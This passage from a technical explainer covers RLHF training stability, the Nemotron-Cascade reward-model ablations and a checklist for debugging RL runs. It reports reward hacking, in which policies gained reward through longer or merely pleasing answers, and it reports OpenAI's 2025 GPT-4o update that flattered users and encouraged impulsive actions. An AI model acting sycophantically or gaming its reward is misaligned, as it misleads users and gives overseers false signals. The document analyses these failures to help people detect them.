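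The summarisation project gives a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that doesn't finish within the token limit. Its reward model learned to score only the end-of-text token, so an unfinished summary has no meaningful score. GPT rated summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with this recipe above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The failed 1-billion-parameter runs used the same settings, so a recipe that works at one model size may fail at another.

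Haque and colleagues automated some of the interventions for models with 70 to 500 million parameters:

- They normalise rewards and clip them at three standard deviations.
- They skip a minibatch if its average probability ratio is above 5.
- They save the trainable weights before each update and restore them if any parameter becomes infinite or undefined.

All fifteen of their configurations trained stably, but PPO improved on SFT only where the SFT model was already fluent and the reward was informative. They suggest trying PPO only if the SFT model's perplexity is below 20. The rollback guards only against numerical failure. The policy that ran words together would not have triggered it, because numerically valid weights can still produce bad text.

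### Nemotron-Cascade

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained two reasoning models, first with RLHF and then with verifiable rewards. The RLHF stage ran for about 800 steps and used token-level averaging. Each batch contained eight sampled responses to each of 128 prompts, with a limit of about 12,000 tokens.

The researchers took the RLHF prompts from the reward model's own preference data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming prompts. Including mathematics in an early experiment lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

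A response that answered an English prompt partly in another language received a score 10 below the lowest in the batch. Under GRPO, if seven responses score close to 0 and this penalty gives the eighth −10, the seven all get advantages of about +0.38, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of them is best.

#### The effect of reward-model size

Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Training against the smallest reward model raised reward by encouraging longer responses, whereas response length stayed much steadier with the largest. The largest also gave the best style-corrected score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, and about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025.

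The two reward models were much closer on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, scoring 92.0 and 95.2. Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't always produce the best policy.

#### Stabilising a run with a 7B reward model

In early runs with the smallest reward model, training collapsed. The researchers tried a KL penalty, sequence-level averaging and reward shaping. Reward shaping normalises the scores within a group, then uses tanh to squeeze them between −1 and 1. The table shows the best checkpoint of each run before it collapsed. Every run had a KL coefficient of 0.001, so the table can't show the penalty's effect.

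| | Token-level | Sequence-level | Sequence-level with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best step | 350 | 550 | 950 |
| ArenaHard | 46.63 | 48.71 | 50.78 |
| ArenaHard, corrected for style | 43.05 | 46.60 | 45.76 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 50.81 | 50.13 | 50.76 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 47.47 | 47.38 | 47.96 |
| AIME 2024 | 64.58 | 65.99 | 65.05 |
| AIME 2025 | 52.55 | 53.23 | 51.20 |

(LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.)

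Sequence-level averaging helped on both versions of ArenaHard and also limited response length. Token-level averaging gives long responses more weight, so the effect on length makes sense if the reward model favours long answers.

Reward shaping kept training stable for 400 more steps. This raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2.1 points but lowered the style-corrected score by 0.8, so the extra steps may have improved style more than substance.

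It's also unclear why shaping helped. Wang and colleagues say that it limits the influence of extreme scores, but GRPO's normalisation already limits any advantage in a group of eight to about 2.65. If GRPO normalises the shaped scores again, it can undo much of the shaping's effect on extreme scores. With scores of 0, 1, 2 and 13, for example, the highest has a normalised score of 1.72. The tanh function lowers this to 0.94, but a second normalisation raises it to 1.71.

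#### The same measures with a 72B reward model

The second comparison trained a stronger 8-billion-parameter model against the largest reward model, either with all three measures or with none.

| | All three measures | None |
|---|---|---|
| Best step | 500 | 600 |
| ArenaHard | 90.03 | 91.04 |
| ArenaHard, corrected for style | 89.11 | 89.37 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.59 | 68.46 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 65.66 | 65.86 |
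| AIME 2024 | 86.20 | 86.33 |
| AIME 2025 | 73.80 | 75.03 |

Leaving the measures out gave similar or slightly better results on every benchmark. Wang and colleagues conclude that teams should add them only when training shows signs of instability. This result also qualifies the earlier warning about removing the KL penalty from runs with a learned reward, since a strong reward model and familiar prompts seem to have made the penalty unnecessary here.

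The two tables use different policies, so they don't isolate the effect of reward-model size. The single-policy test supports the same explanation, but its evidence is more about length and final scores than collapse.

Even in the successful recipe, RLHF lowered scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, though it improved nearly every other benchmark. The reward didn't reveal this drop. Wang and colleagues think the reward model sometimes preferred a generally pleasing answer to one that followed the instructions strictly. They then ran a separate training stage with verifiable instructions.

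### The GPT-4o update

A model with a serious fault can pass both an evaluation by an independent judge and a test with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new model's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the positive results. The hands-on tests hadn't specifically flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it.

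OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. They included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't explain what part the fresher data played or name the shift in rollouts after each policy update as a cause, so the case is evidence about reward design and evaluation, not about the non-stationarity of on-policy training.

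The A/B test may also have been less independent of the training than it seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measurements it uses in such tests, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of feedback. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model could do better in both training and the test.

OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block a release over behavioural problems even when the A/B test results look good. In its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised more ways for users to test models before release.

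### An order of checks

A team can start with the faults that would make later measurements meaningless, then use the more expensive checks to decide where to intervene.

1. Test the software before the full run. Every probability ratio should be 1 before the first gradient step, and the KL from the reference should be zero. After a few updates the KL should be above zero. If it isn't, the policy probably isn't training.
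2. Compare the reward model with people or an independent judge, using the SFT model's own responses to the RL prompts. If it does little better than chance, improve the reward model or change the prompts before tuning PPO or GRPO.
3. At regular checkpoints, read some rollouts, including the highest-scoring ones, and run the judge on fixed prompts. If the judge's scores improve at equal lengths and the text looks sound, a rising KL alone is a weak reason to stop.
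4. If the proxy reward and the judge's scores both fall, look first for an optimisation fault. Check the learning rate, batch lag, critic and share of clipped tokens, along with entropy, zero-variance groups and the gradient norm. Return to a checkpoint from before the decline and change one setting at a time.
5. If the proxy reward rises but the judge's scores don't, label pairs from the current rollouts. If the reward model ranks them badly, keep the earlier checkpoint and retrain or replace the reward model. A stronger KL penalty or sequence-level averaging may allow more useful steps, but neither corrects the scores. If the labellers agree with the reward model, examine the judge.
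6. Before release, run separate tests for qualities that neither the reward nor the judge measures, such as sycophancy and exact instruction-following. If experienced testers feel that something is wrong, find out what they have noticed before relying on the average scores.
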